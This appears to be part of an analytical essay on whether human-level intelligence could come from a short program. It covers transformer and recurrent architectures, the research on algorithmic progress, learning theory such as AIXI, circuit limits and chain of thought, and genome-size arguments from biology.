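By 2025 recurrent networks were roughly level with transformers of the same size. RWKV-7, with 2.9 billion weights, and xLSTM 7B, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, had test scores comparable to those of good transformers, according to their developers. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), by Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA, is a better-controlled comparison of networks with 8 billion weights trained on the same text. The pure Mamba networks matched or beat the transformer on many tests but did worse at copying from the prompt and at learning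 from examples in it. One copying test gave the network a phone book and asked for somebody's number. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

For much larger networks, nearly all the public evidence is about hybrids, and it conflicts. The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid with 456 billion weights in January 2025 and kept the design for its M1 model that June, but went back to ordinary attention in every layer for M2 in October. Its researchers explained that hybrids had looked fine in small tests but were weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger sizes. Also in October, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported that a hybrid with 48 billion weights beat an ordinary-attention version trained with the same recipe. Alibaba has kept its hybrid design for newer and larger models.

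Pure recurrent networks trained from scratch have mostly had fewer than 15 billion weights. They match transformers at that size, but the Tay and MiniMax results are good reasons not to assume that they would still match them at larger sizes.

### Changing one part at a time

Most changes to the transformer make little difference. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed improvements in one codebase and found that most didn't help. They tested each against a transformer with 223 million weights, keeping either the number of weights or the amount of computation about the same, and didn't retune the settings.

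Most of the changes that did help were small (such as gated units and simpler normalization), added weights or computing time, or came from the codebase the researchers were using. The last group suggests that some published gains depended on details of the original software. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that those versions were correct.

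Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 20 changes, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion weights trained on 23 billion tokens. They first trained the baseline with three different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. The baseline averaged 48.3% over 12 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Only two changes passed a strict statistical test, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points, and the one that gained 0.7 points made training break down with all three seeds at 3 billion weights.

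Some changes that barely raised the loss made the model much less capable. Replacing softmax with a function that scores each position independently raised the loss by 2.4% but cut the average benchmark score by 16 points. Two architectures can therefore have nearly equal losses on a scaling curve but differ greatly in what they can do.

Both studies put new ideas at some disadvantage, because a change may need its own settings. Zhao and colleagues found that hyper-connections, the mixed residual lists, lowered scores by two points and failed to train at 3 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4 uses a restricted form of them successfully.

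### How much have better algorithms saved?

Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, so the compute needed for a given result halved roughly every eight months. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true figure may be about ten times lower, because better algorithms tended to appear in models with more compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch later estimated a gain of three times a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64.

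Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gains came from. In small experiments, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. They then extrapolated their curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

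| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between weights and text (Hoffmann's advice instead of Kaplan's) | 3.7 |
| Everything else counted, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Both help more at larger scales, but the later refinements to the transformer do not. A transformer with several parts returned to roughly their 2017 form had an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one.

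The exact figures are uncertain. The largest networks in the experiments used about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP, and the estimate extends the curves to more than 60,000 times that much compute. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also argues that the gain from mixtures of experts grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found 20 at $10^{20}$.

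Some of these estimates also count better text as algorithmic progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold product of the two.

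Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Many changes to the transformer were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, and small runs can't measure that.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public competition shows on a small scale how such gains add up. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible. They began with the 124-million-weight GPT-2 design, which took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, cutting the time to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026). In June, Wang (2026) reported on social media that the company Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as the first run.

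METR classified the records up to March by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques contributed a further factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Early records mostly came from adding parts already known from research, such as rotary positions. The only invention among the first 20 was Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek-V4 later used. Switching to a new attention library took little originality but saved 30%.

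Later gains were smaller and more varied. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with rough estimates of the time each one saved. Adjusting how far back attention reaches saved about 4 seconds, as did varying the batch size. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering changes saved about 9.

According to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the estimated number of operations fell roughly in step with the running time. If that is right, most of the speed-up came from needing less computation rather than from doing the same computation faster.

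The fastest program is still a transformer, although contestants are free to change the network. This is only mild evidence that no equally simple architecture is much better at this size, because the competition started from a transformer and a different design would have to compete with one that has had two years of tuning.

### Two readings of near-parity

Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM, hybrids and ordinary transformers all perform about equally well when they have similar size and training. One explanation is that once a network can train in parallel and make reasonable use of earlier text, what it learns depends mostly on its size and data, and the remaining details make a difference of a few percent. If so, the transformer is one of many short programs that would have worked, which is encouraging for claim D. It also helps claim C, since reaching human-level intelligence wouldn't depend on a special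 feature of the transformer. The LSTM and the Performer show, though, that an architecture does have to meet those two conditions.

The other explanation is that these designs share the same limit. They differ in how they move information between positions, but are otherwise almost the same. They all predict the next token, learn by gradient descent from much the same text, and normally stop changing their weights once training ends. If one of these shared features sets the limit, replacing attention with a running memory won't change it, and the designs will look equally good because they all reach the same limit.

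Selection effects also make other architectures seem to match the transformer more often than they do. Researchers are more likely to publish and scale up a design that matches the transformer than one that falls short, and they usually judge designs on benchmarks where transformers already do well.

Further ties on those benchmarks wouldn't help, because both explanations predict them. A better test would use something that all current designs do badly, such as learning an unfamiliar kind of task from a handful of examples. Researchers could train several architectures at increasing sizes with the same method. If their scores kept rising together towards human performance, that would favour the first explanation. If they all levelled off at about the same point, that alone wouldn't be good evidence for a shared ceiling, because the training text might lack what the task requires. The researchers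 would also have to change one of the features the architectures have in common, for example by updating the weights during use. A large improvement at the same compute would be good evidence that the shared feature had been limiting them.

A third possibility is that a new architecture's advantage over the others grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. Such an advantage could easily be missed in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might even do worse than the alternatives at small scale and better at large scale, in which case only someone willing to pay for a large training run would find out.

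## Can theory settle whether a short program could be enough?

Large training runs are expensive, so it would help if mathematics could settle claim C (scaling this program further would reach human level) or claim D (some short program would suffice) without them. Theorists have proved results that seem to count for or against short programs, but most are narrower than they first appear.

### An ideal predictor in one line

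In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence of bits, now known as Solomonoff induction. AIXI takes its weighting of programs from this method. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write the weight of a string $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a computer that can run any program, the sum covers the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of $x$ followed by 1, divided by the weight of $x$.

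Suppose the bits so far are 0101010101. The program "repeat 01 forever" might take 10 bits, and "print 01 five times, then print 1s forever" might take 18. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-18}$, so the first counts 256 times as much. If these were the only two candidates, the next bit would be 0 with probability 256/257, or about 99.6%.

If a program of $N$ bits produces the sequence, and we always guess the more probable bit under this method, we will guess wrong at most $N$ times, even if the sequence goes on forever. All the weights together add up to at most 1, and the right program has $2^{-N}$ of that. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit had at least half. After $N$ wrong guesses, at most $2^{-N}$ is left. That is the right program's own weight, so no other program remains to cause a mistake. Solomonoff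 proved a similar limit for sources that involve chance.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, extends this from predicting to acting. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $e_i$ is what the agent perceives at step $i$, including a reward $r_i$. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, applied to programs that could be the agent's environment. The rest plans ahead to step $m$: each maximum is a choice by the agent, and each sum covers the ways the environment might respond. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, argues that this is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

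That optimality depends on the choice of programming language and on the preference for short programs. Legg and Hutter later used the same preference to define intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

A bigger problem is that no computer can calculate these sums, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general method can identify all of them. Ignoring long and slow programs makes the sums computable, but they still take far too much computation. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, the length of twelve characters of ordinary text. Running each for 1,000 steps would take $10^{33}$ operations, a hundred million times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. This shortcut also loses the guarantee. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a finding by Tom Sterkenburg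 that no computable approximation can have any of the method's optimality properties.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". AIXI therefore can't support the version of claim D that matters, which is about programs people have enough compute to run.

### Every short predictor has a blind spot

A natural next hope is for a short predictor that a computer can actually run and that is still almost as general. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no such predictor exists. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes. If a computable predictor $p$ can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to $n$ bits, then

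$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant. The predictor has to be about as complex as the most complex sequences it can handle.

The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the bits before it. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence. But the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and flipping each output. A predictor of 80,000 bits, about the size of Karpathy's file, therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of roughly 80,000 bits. To learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, a predictor must itself be about a million bits long.

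This doesn't rule out a short program that does well on the sequences our world produces. A simple predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn a random million-bit string repeated forever, even though the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits.

Legg also describes a predictor of fixed, small size that eventually learns any sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. Given $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, keeps those whose output matches, and uses the first of these in alphabetical order to predict the next bit. The flipping trick still produces a sequence it cannot learn, but computing the 300th bit of that sequence would take more than $10^{90}$ steps. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no physical process is likely to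 produce such a sequence.

That predictor is as impractical as AIXI, since at the hundredth bit it runs some $10^{30}$ programs for up to $10^{30}$ steps each. Every practical predictor has blind spots among the sequences that a practical computer can generate, because a computer that can run the predictor can flip each of its guesses with almost no extra computation. If a computer could simulate a person's guesses, it could likewise generate a sequence that the person always gets wrong. Claim D requires only human-level intelligence, so a blind spot of this kind doesn't count against it.

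A second theorem in Legg's paper limits how far proof can settle the question. In any consistent formal system rich enough to state the problem, there is a limit on $n$ beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity $n$, even when it does. Legg estimates that the limit is around $n = 1000$. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

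### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Legg's results cover all possible predictors. Other theorems are specifically about transformers and start from the fact that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can take in a row before producing the next token stays the same however long the text is.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this precise. It proves that if each number in the network has few digits compared with the length of the text, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that certain shallow circuits can solve. Each gate in these circuits counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a threshold. The circuits can have more gates for longer inputs, but not more layers. Complexity theorists call this class of problems TC⁰.

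The shell game probably lies outside TC⁰. A ball is under the first of five cups, and the text lists swaps: 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 3, stays there, moves to 4 and returns to 1. Whether the last swap moves the ball depends on all the earlier ones. If TC⁰ differs from a slightly larger class called NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through lists of every length in one pass. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

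The limit is also less severe than it sounds, because the swaps don't have to be followed one at a time. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in rounds, as Mamba and similar networks do with their updates, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. If each round took two layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would in principle be enough for $2^{48}$ swaps, or about 280 trillion. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result applies only to exact solutions on long enough inputs.

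The parallel processing that makes transformers quick to train also limits how many steps in a row they can take. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture has a similar limit. If they are right, this is a weakness of the whole approach of training ever larger models on parallel chips.

### What changes with a chain of thought

The limit doesn't apply to a model that can read its own output. In the shell game, the model can write the ball's position after every swap: 3, 3, 4, 1. To write each number, it only has to look up the previous position and the next swap, however long the list is.

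*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the length of the chain affects what a transformer can compute. Its positive results assume an idealized form of attention. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these and later results.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
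|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | hardly more |
| In proportion to $n$ | anything that takes a fixed amount of memory and one step per token, such as the shell game |
| Any power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in a number of steps that grows like a power of $n$ |
| Unlimited | anything a computer can compute |

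For the last row, theorists show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. The transformer can't store the tape, so at every step it writes down which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the current cell, it adds up the moves to get the current position, finds the last step when the machine wrote at that position, and copies the symbol.

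Early versions of this proof needed numbers with unlimited digits or attention that considers only the best matches. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues for ordinary softmax attention. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) cites proofs from 2025 and 2026 for transformers whose size in bits stays constant however long the computation runs. Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so strictly speaking none of them can compute everything computable. The same is true of a laptop, because its memory is limited too, and an agent loop lets a model save notes in files.

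So if there is a program for human-level intelligence that is practical to run, a transformer with the right weights could run it, given a long enough chain of thought. This answers the objection that a transformer couldn't do this even in principle. But it only weakly supports claim C. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few fixed rules, can also run any program, and nobody expects a bigger grid to make it intelligent.

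*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tests whether the theoretical pattern appears in real models. Chains of thought helped three models on mathematics but made almost no difference on MMLU or on ARC, the school science test. The paper's explanation is that the mathematics problems need many steps in a row, while the other tests stay within TC⁰. That may be right, but the paper classified the tests itself. A simpler explanation is that many MMLU questions test recall of a fact, and extra steps don't help if the model hasn't learned it.

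### Swaps in practice

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the one-pass limit by training networks on the shell game, written as code that swaps the values of five variables. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew. A recurrent network with a running matrix, like the one linear attention uses, stayed nearly perfect at every length tested.

Recurrent networks of this kind need the right update rule. When a new key $k$ arrives, the usual rule removes what the matrix already stores for it, and the modified rule can subtract up to twice as much. Take a key that compares two entries, $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and entries of 7 and 3:

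$$(I - kk^T)\begin{pmatrix}7\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\5\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad (I - 2kk^T)\begin{pmatrix}7\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\7\end{pmatrix}$$

The usual rule averages the entries, which erases the difference between them, while the modified rule swaps them. With the usual rule, the recurrent network got only 22% right after 128 swaps, compared with 20% for guessing.

On a second task, looking up one entry in a long list of bits, the results were reversed. The transformer was nearly perfect, but the recurrent network fell to 68% with 128 bits, where guessing gets 50%. A third task combined the two by using swapped variables to look up a bit, and only a hybrid with both kinds of layer stayed essentially perfect. Merrill and colleagues also proved that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network of this kind can do the combined task at every length. The result for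 transformers again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Since the hybrid trains about as fast as a transformer, the tradeoff that Merrill and Sabharwal proposed in 2022 is slightly less strict than transformers alone would suggest.

The same team then trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with a transformer trained in nearly the same way. The hybrid reached the transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. After pre-training it scored lower on code, 17.1% against 19.6%, even though following variables through code was the main example of what the hybrid could do in theory. After further training it scored slightly higher than the transformer on code. In smaller runs, the two designs' scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable. So the hybrid's extra theoretical power may reduce the amount of text a model needs by some factor, but there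 is no sign that it changes how quickly the loss falls with scale.

### What training finds

The transformer may have failed on swaps because it had too few layers, or because training didn't find the method of combining swaps in pairs. We can't tell which from the theorems about circuits and Turing machines, because they describe what a model can do with the best possible weights, which training may never reach.

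The best-known negative results about learning are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. One of them is that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples if all possible data sets are equally likely. For yes-or-no questions, the average is 50%. For instance, the three bits after 0101010101 could be any of eight combinations. If all eight are equally likely, every guess, including 010, gets an average of 1.5 bits right. People sometimes conclude that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it, which would count against claim D.

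Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the world doesn't produce all data sets equally often. Nearly all possible data sets are incompressible noise, while real ones compress well. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on many unrelated problems.

They also present evidence that neural networks have this preference. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formula got longer, much as it does in Solomonoff's weighting, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than a much smaller one did. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights.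 These produced simple repeating sequences of ten bits far more often than chance would.

This is a good reply to no free lunch, but it doesn't establish claim D. In the untrained networks, "simple" meant little more than "repetitive", and a preference for repetition is very different from a preference for good scientific theories. A sequence with a short program can also be practically impossible to learn. Rule 30, the chaotic cellular automaton that the transformers in Finzi's experiment couldn't predict, takes only eight bits to specify. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a transformer can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalize well because it does a fixed amount of computation on each input.

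Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to bring training closer to Solomonoff's ideal by changing the data. They generated random programs, ran them on a simulated universal computer for a limited number of steps, and trained transformers and LSTMs to predict the output. Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on this data also did better on other prediction tasks. On another kind of artificial data, for which the best possible predictor is known, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols. This is impressive, but the sources of the data were much simpler than human language or laboratory experiments.

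In the same paper, Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a network trained on enough of this data would converge to Solomonoff's predictor. The proof assumes that the network can represent that predictor and that training finds it. They call these assumptions unrealistic and say that the conclusion follows "tautologically" from them. Claim C is mostly about whether training finds good weights, so a proof that assumes it does can't support the claim.

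Some newer work tries to prove what transformers can learn. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues' result applies to transformers that an idealized learning procedure would find. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) claims in its title to prove that transformers can learn reasoning that extends to longer problems. Neither result covers learning from ordinary text with a practical amount of compute.

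Theory therefore rules out few of the claims and proves none of the strong ones. It rules out a short, computable predictor that can learn everything, and probably a transformer that handles arbitrarily long chains of dependent steps without writing out intermediate steps, but claims C and D require neither. To prove claim C, someone would have to show that training on a feasible amount of data finds weights good enough for human-level work. Nobody yet has the mathematical description of the data that this proof would need, including what makes human writing and the physical world learnable.

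## Does biology show that the recipe for intelligence is short?

Biology suggests that a short program might be enough for human-level intelligence, though nobody can prove it. Every human brain grows from a fertilized egg whose DNA would almost fit on a compact disc. If so little inherited information can lead to a brain that learns physics, a program for human-level intelligence might not have to be long either.

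### Counting the genome

DNA is a chain of base pairs, each of which has four possible forms and so needs two bits to specify. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, which is 750 megabytes.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares this with the brain's wiring in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). He assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would take

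$$10^{11}\times10^{3}\times37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't contain a wiring diagram. It can contain rules for growing one, and chance and experience have to settle the rest. Since a healthy child with an ordinary upbringing becomes intelligent, those rules are enough to start from.

In a very small brain, the genome could list every connection between neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect takes only $302^2 \approx 91{,}000$ bits, and its genome can hold 200 million bits.

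Most of the 750 megabytes in the human genome probably does nothing useful. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) looked for stretches where natural selection has removed insertions and deletions, a sign that changes there do harm. They estimated that 8.2% of the genome, or about 62 megabytes, is constrained in this way. Genome length is a poor guide to useful content, since the marbled lungfish has over 40 times as much DNA as a person.

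The brain's share of those 62 megabytes depends on which genes one counts. *Global gene expression profiling of healthy human brain* (Negi and Guda, 2017) found that 84% of genes are active in at least one of 190 brain structures, but many of those genes do the same job in other organs. *Defining the Human Brain Proteome Using Transcriptomics and Antibody-Based Profiling* (Sjöstedt, Fagerberg and colleagues, 2015) estimated that only about 3% of protein-coding genes are much more active in the brain than elsewhere. Multiplying 62 megabytes by these percentages gives a crude range of 2 to 52 megabytes.

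### Kurzweil's and Nielsen's figures

The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the genome argument. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he estimates that the genome contains 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 his estimate was 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain and equated the brain's half to a million lines of code.

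Kurzweil says he gets such figures by removing repeated sequences and compressing the rest. That step is doubtful, because many of the repeats are imperfect copies, and specialized DNA compression programs reduce its size by only around a fifth. But counting only the constrained part of the genome gives a similar figure, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the compression.

Michael Nielsen instead compares human and chimpanzee DNA in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015). The two differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes "for the sake of argument" that half of this difference, 125 million bits, concerns the brain. At about one bit per letter of English, that is equivalent to 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles.

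He also guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in that difference rather than in what the two species share. Zador, however, sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new neurobiological principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, the difference is more like a patch that needs an existing program to run. The count of base pairs is also dated. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* explains that earlier ape genomes lacked detail in some of the regions that change most.

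| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's file | 10 kilobytes |
| nanochat | 330 kilobytes |
| Human and chimpanzee brains, genetic difference (Nielsen) | 16 megabytes |
| Useful part of the genome (Kurzweil) | 23 megabytes |
| PyTorch's compiled code | 37 megabytes |
| Constrained part of the genome (Rands and colleagues) | 62 megabytes |
| Whole genome | 750 megabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights | 800 gigabytes |
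| Human brain wiring, listed in full (Zador) | 460 terabytes |

The biological figures are small compared with the wiring but large compared with Karpathy's file. Even Nielsen's is about 1,600 times as long as the file. These figures are rough upper limits, so the essential part could be much shorter, but this arithmetic doesn't show that it would fit in 200 lines.

### What genes leave to the cell

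In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (August 2010), the biologist PZ Myers attacks Kurzweil's premise that the design of the brain is in the genome. He argues that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings, so Myers regards the genome as data and this process of development as the program. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Biologists had to discover that role by experiment because nobody could work it out from the protein's sequence.

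This is a strong objection to building a brain by reading its genome. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do so, and was only using the genome to estimate how complex the brain's design is. Myers rejected that estimate too. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), he wrote that if a seed starts a process and later interactions add information, the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. For example, you can't tell how long an operating system or a game is by counting the transistors in the Intel chip it runs on.

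Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something, helps to sort this out. If a computer could in principle simulate the physics, then

$$K(\text{brain}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{egg, womb}) + K(\text{physics}) + K(\text{chance}) + K(\text{experience}) + c$$

The interactions between cells have no term of their own because they follow from the other terms, just as AlphaZero's weights follow from the rules of chess and a training program. Myers is right that the genome's size alone doesn't limit the complexity of an adult brain, but the information that isn't in the genome has to come from one of the other terms.

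The egg and the womb probably add little to the recipe in the genome, because genes encode most of the machinery that reads them and the mother's body grows from a similar genome. But an egg also inherits some structure directly from the mother's cells, and nobody has measured how much that adds.

The laws of physics are short to state, and the genome doesn't have to encode them for an embryo to develop. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) discuss the comparison of the genome to a cake recipe, which doesn't have to describe the chemistry of baking. They prefer to think of the genome as a compressed code that development expands, much as some neural networks generate a picture of a horse from a short list of numbers. They consider it an open question how much of development the physics of cells accounts for by itself.

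Chance adds an enormous amount of detail to the brain. Myers points out that each pyramidal neuron in the cortex is unique, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences between them. He says these differences matter, and they surely do for a person's memories and character. But each healthy person gets a different set of chance differences and still becomes intelligent, so no particular set can be necessary for intelligence in general.

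That leaves experience, which Myers compares to software. The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* estimates that an American child overhears at most about 150 megabytes of text by the age of ten. It assumes that sight, touch and play add little beyond what adults talk about, which seems too convenient. Even so, most of an adult's knowledge comes from experience, so the genome argument can only apply to the system that learns it.

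### Short in chemistry, long in Python

A recipe that is short for cells might be long for a computer. In theory, though, one could write an interpreter for chemistry in Python and run the genome on it, and the interpreter might even be fairly short.

Running it would be hopeless. A newborn's brain has more than $10^{25}$ atoms, and simulations of molecules typically advance about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds) at a time. Nine months is about $2.4\times10^7$ seconds, so at one operation per atom per step the total is

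$$10^{25}\times10^{15}\times2.4\times10^{7} \approx 2\times10^{47}$$

This estimate is about $10^{22}$ times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It ignores that the brain starts small, which would lower it, and that each atom needs far more than one operation, which would raise it. A usable program would have to skip the chemistry and compute what matters for intelligence directly, and no theorem guarantees that such a program is as short as the genome.

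*Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post on the Kurzweil–Myers dispute, argues that the recipe for intelligence is very probably short. DNA has a special advantage at tasks like folding proteins or copying cells, because its physical form performs part of the task. Intelligence isn't a side effect of how cells work, so there is no obvious reason why it should have a shorter description in chemistry than in code. By this reasoning, a program as capable as a human brain should fit in about 50 million bytes, even if a simulation of the brain would not.

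That is a sensible default, but the post's "overwhelmingly probable" is too strong. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find uses for whatever cells do easily. A growing nerve fibre can follow a chemical trail with a few receptors, whereas a program would also need code for the trail. But some operations take less to specify in Python, which multiplies two long numbers with a single symbol, something a brain can barely do. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

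### What it cost to find

This recipe evolved through trial and error on what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals". In a 2020 report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems together performed about $10^{41}$ FLOP over roughly a billion years. That is ten quadrillion times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Engineers may need far less than evolution did. Evolution doesn't calculate which change to a genome would help, whereas gradient descent does this for every weight at every step. Engineers can also borrow ideas from existing brains. But they would be looking for one program among the $2^{400{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs of 50 million bytes, and it would be hard to copy from the genome, which didn't evolve to be readable.

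One could avoid the search by counting evolution as part of the program. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* notes in a footnote that human-level intelligence might then be much simpler to describe. The program might need only a few pages of physics and a suitable starting state. But this version of claim D, that some short program would suffice, has the same defect as AIXI, because the program would take too much computation for anyone to run.

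### The genomic bottleneck

Zador also points out that animals can do a great deal before they have had time to learn. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from evolution rather than a clever learning method, and that evolution had to encode it in a genome too small to list the brain's connections. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and suspects that it is useful because the genome has room only for general wiring rules.

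Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights. To train it, the researchers repeat a cycle:

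1. They train the large network briefly on its task.
2. They train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it can.
3. They reset the large network to the weights that the small one generates, and start again.

The table shows how well the large network does on unseen images immediately after the small network generates it. A random network would get about 10%.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score after ordinary training |
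|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

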